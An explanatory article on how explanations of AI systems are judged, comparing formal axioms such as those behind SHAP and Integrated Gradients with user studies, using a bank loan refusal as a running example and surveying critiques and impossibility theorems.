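# Formal properties versus user studies in judging explanations of AI systems

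## What is being judged, and the two ways of judging it

Many AI systems turn a long list of inputs into one prediction through calculations that nobody can follow by eye. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to work out why such a system gave its output. Its basic tool is the explanation method, a procedure that takes a model and one of its outputs and returns an account of why the model produced it. Many such methods exist. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used them. Their answers covered 40 different methods, and 44% of respondents said they had not known how to check whether an explanation was good.

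Researchers can judge an explanation of an AI system by testing whether it has certain formal properties, or by giving it to people and measuring what they understand or decide with it. An explanation that does well on one kind of test can do badly on the other.

### One loan refusal, three explanations

Take a bank whose model scores loan applications. An applicant with a credit score of 580, an income of $28,000 and $10,000 of debt asks for a loan, and the bank refuses. The figures come from an illustration in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), which explains the refusal with a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output:

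| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Credit score (580) | −0.35 |
| Annual income ($28,000) | −0.25 |
| Existing debt ($10,000) | −0.15 |
| Length of employment | +0.10 |

Negative numbers count against the applicant. SHAP computes the numbers by averaging the change a feature makes to the prediction over all combinations of the other features. For an image, the same idea produces a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels.

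The applicant cannot learn from this table what would have got the loan approved. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have been enough. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives an exact definition. Let C be the decision system, I the application, and I′(E) the application after resetting the features in a set E to some reference value, such as the population average. Then E is a counterfactual explanation if C(I′(E)) ≠ C(I), while C(I′(E′)) = C(I) for every smaller set E′ inside E. Resetting all the features in E changes the decision, but resetting only some of them does not. One refusal can have several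 such explanations. The paper lists three for a single credit denial: the loan amount, the income, and a pair of credit-score features.

The bank can also give its reasons in prose, increasingly written by a language model. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave language models an applicant's details, the typical values among accepted applicants and the three features with the largest SHAP values, and asked for a letter. In one letter, the model told a German applicant that the 48-month repayment period had weighed most heavily against the application, since approved applicants averaged around 18 months. The case for prose is that applicants cannot be expected to know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means. They may also have a legal claim to something readable, because Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk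 systems, including credit scoring, a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation".

### Properties and people

Some questions about the bank's table can be answered without human participants, such as whether the features with large numbers really move the model's score, and whether a nearly identical application would get a nearly identical table. A desideratum is a property that an explanation is said to need. An axiom is a desideratum stated as an exact mathematical condition on the explanation method. If a computer can score an explanation for a desideratum without human participants, the score is a computed metric. Other questions about the table require a person, such as whether a loan officer who has read it can predict what the model will do with the next application, or catch a refusal that the model got wrong.

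In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations into three levels, and later papers have kept the names of those levels.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formal definition as a proxy for the quality of an explanation and involves no human participants. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a case close to the bank's, in which a notice is scored on how well it names the principal reasons for a denial. The procedure takes the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant and divides it among the factors. Among notices of equal length, the best is the one whose named factors have the largest average share. If the numbers in the bank's table were those shares, a notice citing credit score and income would average 0.30 towards refusal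 and one citing income and debt 0.20, so the first would rank higher. This takes little beyond computing time and needs no ethics approval, but the proxy may be badly chosen. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore thought this kind of evaluation most appropriate for kinds of model that human experiments had already validated, though they also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

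*Human-grounded* evaluation uses real people, usually lay people, on a simplified task. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants accepted or rejected loan requests. Some worked without AI, some saw a model's prediction, and others also saw similar past applicants, a rule or a set of counterfactuals. A common task at this level is forward simulation, which measures understanding by having a person predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They later predicted its output on the same inputs again with the benefit of explanations, so any gain should come from the explanations. In counterfactual simulation, a person changes an input to alter the model's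 prediction. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), for instance, participants had to do this by changing one attribute as little as possible.

User studies are affordable. The one in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) recruited 173 crowd workers and cost about $4,000. None of the explanations it tested helped people predict the model's output, but two kinds helped them edit a text to lower the model's confidence. Whether an explanation counts as improving "understanding" therefore depends on the task the experimenter picks.

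*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with the people who do the real job. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional fraud analysts review payments flagged by an online retailer's deployed model. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, then both with an explanation. Based on average decision times, the 1,300 reviews took about 17 hours of expert work. The harder part is getting access to a live system and to the few people who know how to use it. The researchers limited the first two stages to 200 transactions each, partly because the analysts had little time.

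The same experiment shows why usefulness needs a careful definition. Here it means the measured gain that an explanation gives a person on a stated task, compared with no explanation. The analysts were right 51% of the time with the data and the model's score, and 57% to 60% of the time when they also had an explanation, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a sample of this size. With the data alone, they were right 62% of the time, though they worked more slowly. Comparing explanations only with the bare score might therefore suggest a gain, even though the analysts did at least as well without the model's output. A study that uses real experts can also be unrealistic in other respects. Half of the transactions in this sample were fraudulent. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa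 and colleagues (2022) tested the same analysts again at the actual fraud rate of 15%, measured money lost instead of errors, and found no evidence that the explanations added anything.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Two more terms, faithfulness and plausibility, appear throughout the literature. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model, from plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to people. They complain that many papers conflate the two. In the loan refusal example, they are fairly easy to tell apart.

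A letter to the applicant can be plausible and unfaithful. Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-risk system, described in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, in which a small language model turned the four strongest factors into a short rationale. In the case they audited, the rationale read well but presented three of the four factors as raising the applicant's risk when, according to the attributions, they lowered it. This is one case from a model with 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so it is weak evidence of how often better models make such mistakes. The audit also compared the rationale only with the attributions, not with the credit model itself, so a rationale could pass even if the attributions were wrong.

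An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. Suppose the bank's model has picked up a quirk in its training data and marks down anyone who applies late at night. A table with "time of application" at the top would be faithful, but most applicants would find it absurd. The fault is in the model, and a developer would want to see that table.

Faithfulness does not guarantee usefulness either. An example adapted from Fernández-Loría and colleagues shows this with two imaginary banks. The first refuses anyone who has a low income *or* wants a large loan. The second refuses only people who have a low income *and* want a large loan. Both banks refuse an applicant with both problems, and SHAP, applied to the decision, gives the same table each time, with one half for income and one half for loan size. Both tables are correct, but they do not show that the applicant must fix both problems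 at the first bank and only one of them at the second.

A counterfactual explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help the applicant. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a perfectly faithful counterfactual that would require the applicant to change their age or race. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes a subtler problem, which is that the model doesn't show which of several changes would be easiest for a particular person. One counterfactual might require the applicant to cut debt by $5,000 and raise savings by half, while another might require finding a job that pays $500 more a week.

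An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random but meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. At the bank, such a system would show sensible-looking reasons beside good decisions and gibberish beside bad ones. Loan officers would soon learn to overrule the gibberish and would make better decisions, even though the stated reasons didn't describe how the model reached its own. The case is contrived, but any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect.

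An explanation can also improve forward simulation without being useful. A loan officer may learn to predict all of the model's refusals, including the mistaken ones, and be no better at spotting the mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out more generally that hardly anyone's job consists of predicting a model's output, so the skill is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for making good decisions.

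Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness entirely, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. This argument seems right about people's opinions but has less force against their predictions. The same paper lists forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's decision from only the input and the explanation, among the existing ways to test whether an explanation reproduces the model's decisions. Faithfulness is still hard to measure without human judgement, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Every faithfulness score is therefore a proxy that rests on some assumption, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the verdicts can vary across tasks and models.

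### How often researchers use each

Property checks are much more common than tests with people. How much more common depends on who is counting.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the research database Scopus and found 18,254 papers with terms for explainable or interpretable AI in the title or abstract. A narrower search for terms such as "user feedback" left 253. The team read these, excluded 16 as off topic and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

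That number is best read as a lower bound. The narrower search catches "user evaluation" and "user test" but not "user study" or "participants", and it misses any experiment not mentioned in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues also excluded reviews, workshop papers and work in other languages. They argue that even a tenfold error would only bring the share to 7%, but the error could be larger. They cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which had evaluated with users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) kept 1,346 papers on healthcare alone for full reading after screening titles and abstracts. Its screeners let doubtful cases through, so 1,346 is not a count of user studies, but it suggests that a filter leaving 253 papers for all of XAI was very strict.

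Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at a smaller and more uniform group of 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They date the papers to 2023 and 2024, though their breakdown includes ICLR 2025. About 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and 11% claimed a user study. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, then checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. That sample is small, little more than one answer per question, and a 12% error rate is large relative to a finding of 11%. However, the user-study figure stays between 9% and 11% at every conference, and whether a paper ran a user study is one of the easier questions on the list.

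The bigger limitation is that the survey left out human-computer interaction venues, where, as its authors acknowledge, user studies are more common. A supplementary check of 2025 papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and ACL, a language-processing one, found a share of 19% to 20%. So the 11% figure applies to the core machine-learning conferences and probably understates the share in the field as a whole.

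Both counts also include human studies regardless of their quality. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they thought the output was explainable, which measures plausibility.

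## Axioms for explanation methods

Axioms are the strictest of the property checks because researchers prove, rather than measure, whether a method meets them. In an axiomatic argument for an explanation method, a researcher states conditions that any good method should meet, then proves that only one method meets them all. Anyone who rejects that method has to say which condition is wrong.

Axioms appeal partly because explanation methods are hard to test empirically. A common test is to alter the pixels that a saliency map marks as important and check whether the model's score falls. But the score might fall only because the altered image is unlike those in the training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned to axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because they could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altered data, a flawed model and a flawed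 explanation method.

### The Shapley value and SHAP

The best-known axioms come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for a group of players to divide what they earn together. Let N be the set of n players and v(S) the amount that a subset S could earn without the others, with v(∅) = 0. Player i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out player i. The second bracket is what player i adds by joining S. The first is the share of all n! possible orders of arrival in which exactly the players in S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore the player's average contribution over all the orders in which the group could assemble.

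Only this division meets four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the players' shares add up to v(N), the whole group's earnings.
- *Symmetry*: two players who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- *Dummy*: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if the players play two games, each player's share of the combined earnings is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

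Lundberg and Lee applied the Shapley value to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and called the result SHAP. The features are the players, and the amount divided among them is the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output. Efficiency then becomes completeness, the axiom that the attributions sum to the difference between the output and a baseline output.

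Lundberg and Lee considered every explanation of the form φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is the number assigned to that feature. Six existing methods have this form, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single input. The paper sets three conditions. *Local accuracy* requires the numbers to add up to the model's output. *Missingness* requires an absent feature to get zero. *Consistency* requires that a feature's number not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present. Only Shapley values satisfy all three, so any method of this form that produces other numbers, including LIME with its usual settings, violates local accuracy or consistency.

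The theorem applies only after someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent. The formula needs a value v(S) for every subset S of features, but most models cannot run with inputs missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the choice of value function as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the known values of the features in S. Because this is difficult to compute, they approximated it by treating the features as independent.

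### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues started from neural networks and a different set of axioms. They show that an obvious explanation method, multiplying each feature's value by its gradient, can give no credit to a feature that affected the output. The gradient measures how fast the network's output changes as one input changes slightly. Their example is a network with a single input x, whose output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives x no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

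"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proposes two fundamental axioms for attribution methods. The first is *sensitivity*. If an input differs from a baseline in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The baseline is a reference input that stands for absence, such as a black image. The second is *implementation invariance*, which requires that two networks get the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if they work differently inside. Several methods in use at the time broke one axiom or the other.

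Integrated Gradients satisfies both by adding up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

In the one-input network, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. With many features, the attributions also add up to the change in the output, so Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness.

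A straight line is one of many paths from the baseline to the input, and each path gives a different method. Sundararajan and colleagues used a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to argue that only such path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, a dummy axiom and *linearity*. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions. They also argued that, among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two interchangeable features with equal values.

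Other researchers later found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes the counterexamples and offers repaired versions of the claims. One version uses five axioms: linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Integrated gradients is again the only method that satisfies the axioms, but it is harder to believe that every good explanation must satisfy all five.

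Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a method could also meet their axioms by averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number at every point after the baseline on the straight line to the input. Shapley values give ½ to each feature, because the output stays at 0 until both have moved. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". They also had a practical reason for choosing Integrated Gradients, which needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Shapley values average over all orderings of the features, and the 10,000 features of a 100-by-100 image have an astronomical number of orderings.

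### A copied feature

Even if everyone uses Shapley values, the axioms can allow two answers. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and x₂ is always a copy of x₁. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features.

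One way to handle an absent feature is to draw its value independently of the features already known. Another is to draw it conditionally, from cases that match the known features. The expected outputs are:

| Known features | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. With independent draws, knowing x₂ gives no information about x₁, so the expected output stays at 0.5. With conditional draws, x₂ = 1 means x₁ must be 1 too.

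Each feature's attribution is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Under independent draws, x₁ adds 0.5 and x₂ adds nothing in either order, so the attributions are 0.5 and 0. Under conditional draws, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are 0.25 and 0.25.

Both answers satisfy all the Shapley axioms. Each pair sums to 0.5, as efficiency requires. Under independent draws, x₂ is a dummy and gets zero. Under conditional draws, x₂ is not a dummy, because learning its value changes the expected output. The two features then contribute equally to every group, so symmetry requires equal shares. Additivity holds because the Shapley formula is linear in v. Janzing and colleagues explain that the dummy axiom applies to the game, meaning the table of expected outputs, and not to the model itself, so the conditional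 version can credit a feature that the model ignores without breaking the axiom.

The axioms therefore don't favor either answer, so the choice has to depend on what the user wants to know. Suppose x₁ is an applicant's postcode and x₂ is their ethnicity, and the two always go together. An applicant who wants to know which entry on the form affected the score should get 0.5 and 0. An auditor who suspects that the bank is using postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity would learn more from 0.25 and 0.25.

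Janzing and colleagues think that independent draws are right in general, because an explanation should show what happens when someone changes the inputs to the algorithm. This supports the calculation Lundberg and Lee performed but contradicts the definition they gave. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a third option, which uses knowledge of how features affect one another in the world. The attributions are then 0.5 and 0 if x₁ causes x₂, but 0.25 and 0.25 if x₂ causes x₁. This option also satisfies symmetry, so the axioms don't rule it out either.

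### Objections to SHAP

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between independent and conditional draws a catch-22.

Independent draws require running the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) in the copied-feature example. This does no harm when the model ignores x₂. But a model whose output was x₂ would make the same predictions in every real case, and its attributions would be 0 and 0.5, the reverse of the original model's. Someone could exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates, which made the explanations look fair.

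Conditional draws avoid impossible inputs, but the results depend on which columns count as features. Suppose a bank approves only applicants with a high income and low debt, and half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the other. For an applicant who meets both, income and debt get attributions of 0.375 each. If the bank adds a column that duplicates the debt column, the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive give 0.417 for income and 0.167 for each debt column, or 0.333 for the two together. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different numbers even though the bank's decisions have not changed.

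SHAP's inventors, Lundberg and Lee, answered this part of the criticism in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which they wrote with Chen, Janizek and colleagues. They argue that each version suits some purposes, since independent draws are "true to the model" and conditional draws are "true to the data". In their first demonstration, they trained a model on real loans and let simulated applicants reset up to ten features to the average, in the order that SHAP ranked them. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws. In the second, they simulated patients' responses to a drug so that they depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the ranking from conditional draws recovered more of the 40.

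The distinction is sensible, but the loan experiment is weak evidence for it. For a linear model, the attribution from independent draws is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The experiment measured the same quantity, how much the model's score changes when the feature moves to its mean, so the result was close to guaranteed. The experiment also involved no real applicants.

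Other objections apply whichever version one uses. Shapley values would not be unique without the additivity axiom, which Kumar and colleagues consider hard to justify for models that do not simply add up their inputs. If a model multiplies two independent features, each with an average of zero, and their values are 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each feature is credited with 5. The credit is split equally whatever the two values are. This split is defensible because the expected output is zero until both values are known, but it doesn't indicate which feature to change.

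Their example about advice is more damaging. Suppose a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, compared with an average of 0, so SHAP gives x a contribution of +2. A person who saw that number and knew their x was above average might try to raise x further, which would lower the score.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, go further and call Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". They define a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. Their example has four features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. When all four features are 0, the output is 0, and the only minimal set that guarantees this output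 consists of features 2, 3 and 4. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 0.17 while the other three get −0.12 each, which makes it look the most important.

They then examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature scored highest of all. These percentages make the problem look more common than it is, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. Their totals show that about 10% and 0.16% of all inputs are affected. Trained models are also not a random sample of logical functions. However, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones with any number of binary features, and Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley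 Values for XAI*, extend the argument to features with more than two values.

SHAP's inventors do not seem to have replied directly, but the example suggests a reply. Someone who knew nothing about the input would put the chance of an output of 1 at 3/16. On learning that feature 1 is 0, they should raise it to 3/8. The Shapley value averages changes in expectation like this one, while relevance is about what guarantees the output, and a feature can matter for one and not the other. *Null importance* (2026) argues more generally that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the value function.

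The critics have partly accepted this. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), which Marques-Silva and Huang wrote with Létoffé, keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function so that irrelevant features get zero, which makes the scores harder to compute. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also keeps Shapley values and redefines the SHAP scores. All three still object strongly to SHAP in its existing form, and their *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) treats it as a prime example of a method that lacks rigour. Their objection seems right about one natural reading of the bank's table, in which the largest number marks the feature that settled the decision. But it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong as averages of changes in expectation.

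### Axioms for counterfactual explanations

The axiomatic approach has recently spread to counterfactual explanations. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) propose nine axioms. They treat an explanation as a set of feature values, such as "income = $35,000", and an explainer as a procedure that returns one or more explanations for a given decision.

| Axiom | What it requires |
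|---|---|
| Success | The explainer always returns at least one explanation. |
| Non-triviality | It never returns an empty explanation. |
| Equivalence | Two inputs with the same decision get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the input already has. |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values shared by every input that gets this decision. |
| Sceptical validity | Changing all the values in the explanation, and nothing else, always changes the decision, whatever the new values are. |
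| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the input does not have. |
| Strong validity | No input with the values in the explanation gets the current decision. |
| Weak validity | Putting the values in the explanation into this input changes its decision. |

No explainer can satisfy all nine axioms, partly because feasibility requires values that the input has and novelty requires values that it lacks. The two axioms correspond to different kinds of counterfactual. Feasibility corresponds to necessary reasons, which are things true of the input without which the decision would have been different, and novelty to sufficient reasons, which are things untrue of the input that would have changed the decision.

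Amgoud and Cooper illustrate the difference with a system that decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach whenever the weather is hot. It chooses the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema. On a hot day, "hot" is a necessary reason for the beach, because any other temperature would change the decision. This explanation satisfies coreness, since every beach trip happens in hot weather.

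Now suppose it is freezing, the friend likes reading, and the system picks the cinema. "If it had been hot" satisfies strong validity, because hot weather never leads to the cinema. "If the friend had liked skiing" satisfies only weak validity. It would change the decision on this freezing day, but the system would still pick the cinema for a skier in mild weather. This decision has no necessary reason, because there is no value or pair of values that always changes the outcome when replaced.

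Amgoud and Cooper prove that different combinations of the axioms correspond to five families of explainer, so the axioms do not single out one best method as Shapley's do for a given game. Nearly all existing methods, including those that tell a rejected loan applicant what income would have been enough, belong to the family that satisfies novelty and weak validity. Methods in this family differ mainly in how they measure which change is smallest. The axioms do not specify this measure, even though it determines whether the bank tells an applicant to earn more or borrow less.

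### Evidence that users need these properties

Lundberg and Lee tested their theorem's conclusion on people. They asked participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to divide credit in two simple cases. In the first, 30 participants explained a sickness score of 2, where the score was 5 if a patient had either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. In the second, 52 participants divided credit among three men who together earned $5 because the best of them had answered five questions correctly, while the others had answered four and none. With zero as the baseline, Shapley values give each symptom 1 point and the men $3, $2 and nothing. Participants' explanations agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method.

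This supports the idea that SHAP matches intuitions about fair credit, at least in small problems. But Lundberg and Lee compared the methods with the most common answer, which does not show how much people disagreed. The participants also already knew the rule that produced the output and did not have to learn anything from an explanation, so the study measured plausibility, not usefulness. Neither case included a feature that carried information about another, so the results cannot help choose between independent and conditional draws.

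Sundararajan and colleagues defended their axioms by argument, and illustrated the method on image, text and chemistry models. Amgoud and Cooper cite cognitive science research which found that people generally prefer short explanations. They conclude that necessary reasons "seem more compatible with human preferences", because one such reason can stand for a range of possible changes. They did not test this with participants, and necessary reasons do not always exist. Brevity, the property their cited research supports, is not among their nine axioms, so an explainer could satisfy every axiom in its family and still give long explanations.

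Kumar and colleagues cite two user studies of SHAP. Both tested SHAP as a whole, so they can show only whether a method based on these axioms helped, not whether any one axiom matters. Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a model's predictions were correct.

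## Theorems on the limits of the axioms

Kumar and colleagues showed with a single function that a large positive attribution can lead someone to make a harmful change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that the problem is general. Its theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP. If the model could be almost any neural network, these attributions may be no better than random guessing for inferring how it behaves near the input.

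### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose two models each have one input, with f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at x = 1. Completeness therefore requires the attribution at x = 1 to be 1 for both models. But if x increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88. Someone who has only the output and the attribution cannot tell whether increasing x would raise or lower the output.

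Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an explanation as testing a hypothesis about the model, such as "raising x slightly would lower the output". The reader looks at the attribution and answers yes or no by some rule, which may involve chance. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a yes answer across all possible models for which the hypothesis is true, and specificity is the lowest probability of a no answer across those for which it is false. A reader who ignores the explanation and says yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. An explanation helps, in this sense, only if it lets the reader get a total above 1.

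The theorem states that no rule can have worst-case sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1. The proof for f and g is short. Their attributions are the same, so any rule answers yes with the same probability p for both models. The reader is then right about g with probability p and right about f with probability 1 − p, and these add up to 1. Adding more possible models can only lower the worst-case values, so the limit still holds. The natural rule, "raise x if its attribution is positive", is always right about f and always wrong about g.

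The same argument works with many features, using models that add up a separate function for each feature. Linearity allows each function to be treated on its own, and completeness then fixes the feature's attribution as the function's value at the input minus its average value over the baseline. Changing the function only away from the input can give that average, and therefore the attribution, any chosen value, so any behaviour near the input is compatible with any attribution.

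This construction works only if the class of models contains the bent functions and the baseline lies at least partly outside the region the reader is asking about. Neural networks easily meet the first condition, but linear models do not. If the bank's score were linear and the average income were $53,000, an attribution of −0.25 for an income of $28,000 would mean that each extra $1,000 adds 0.01 to the score. The paper also leaves open what happens when SHAP uses conditional draws. In that version, a feature can get credit for another feature's function, as the copied feature did, so the functions cannot be treated separately.

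### Recourse and spurious features

Recourse is a change that a person could make to get a better decision. The theorem applies to it directly, because a loan applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help is testing a hypothesis about how the model treats inputs close to their application. The applicant cannot answer that question from the −0.25 for income in the bank's table without also knowing something about the kind of function the model computes.

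The theorem also applies to spurious features, which a model should not be using. A developer might want to know whether a model that reads X-rays responds to a hospital's label in the corner of the image. Attributions can miss such a response or wrongly suggest one. The function 4x(1 − x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so with a baseline of 0 its attribution at x = 1 is 0, even though moving x to 0.9 raises the output to 0.36. The opposite happens in the network that Sundararajan and colleagues used to motivate their sensitivity axiom. Its output rises until x = 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the attribution is 1 even though small changes to x don't affect the output.

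An attribution of 0 in that network is the right answer if the user wants to know whether a small change to the current input would affect the output, although Sundararajan and colleagues considered it a mistake. The plain gradient gives this answer, and it also separates f from g, since at x = 1 it is 1 for f and −1 for g. So a method that fails the sensitivity axiom can do better on this task than one that passes. The gradient is less reliable for larger changes. At x = 0.7, g has a positive gradient of 0.2, but increasing x to 1.1 lowers the output from 1.12 to 0.88.

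Some developers instead want to know whether a feature is related to what the model predicts. Suppose one instrument records the temperature plus a random error, and a second records only that error. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so it needs the second reading even though that reading has no statistical association with the temperature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to such variables, known as suppressors. The paper presents this as a defect. It is a defect for someone looking for causes or predictors of temperature, but an explanation that left out the second reading would misdescribe the model.

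Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task and then testing the model on it directly. A single evaluation at x = 1.1 is enough to tell f from g. The number of evaluations needed grows with the number of features and the size of the region. A rejected applicant also usually cannot run the bank's model. A counterfactual explanation avoids part of this difficulty, because whoever produces it has already checked that the model's decision changes for the new input.

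### Worst cases and ordinary models

The theorem measures sensitivity and specificity in the worst case, so a rule for reading attributions could be right about 99% of the networks people train and still score no better than random guessing. The paper also considers average performance, but an average requires an assumption about which models are likely, which is hard to justify for neural networks. The paper's experiments are better evidence that the worst case matters, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients often came close to random guessing on trained networks too, across eight datasets.

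*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines what a user must already know about a model for an explanation to be informative. Its minimal requirement is that an explanation reveal something about the model that the user could not deduce from the prediction alone. Under weak assumptions about the model, common explanation methods fail this test. SHAP, for example, fails on decision trees in general but passes if the user knows that the tree is shallow. The paper conjectures informally that useful local explanations exist for every input only if the model is already simple. If that is right, these methods work best on simple models, which have the least need for explanation.

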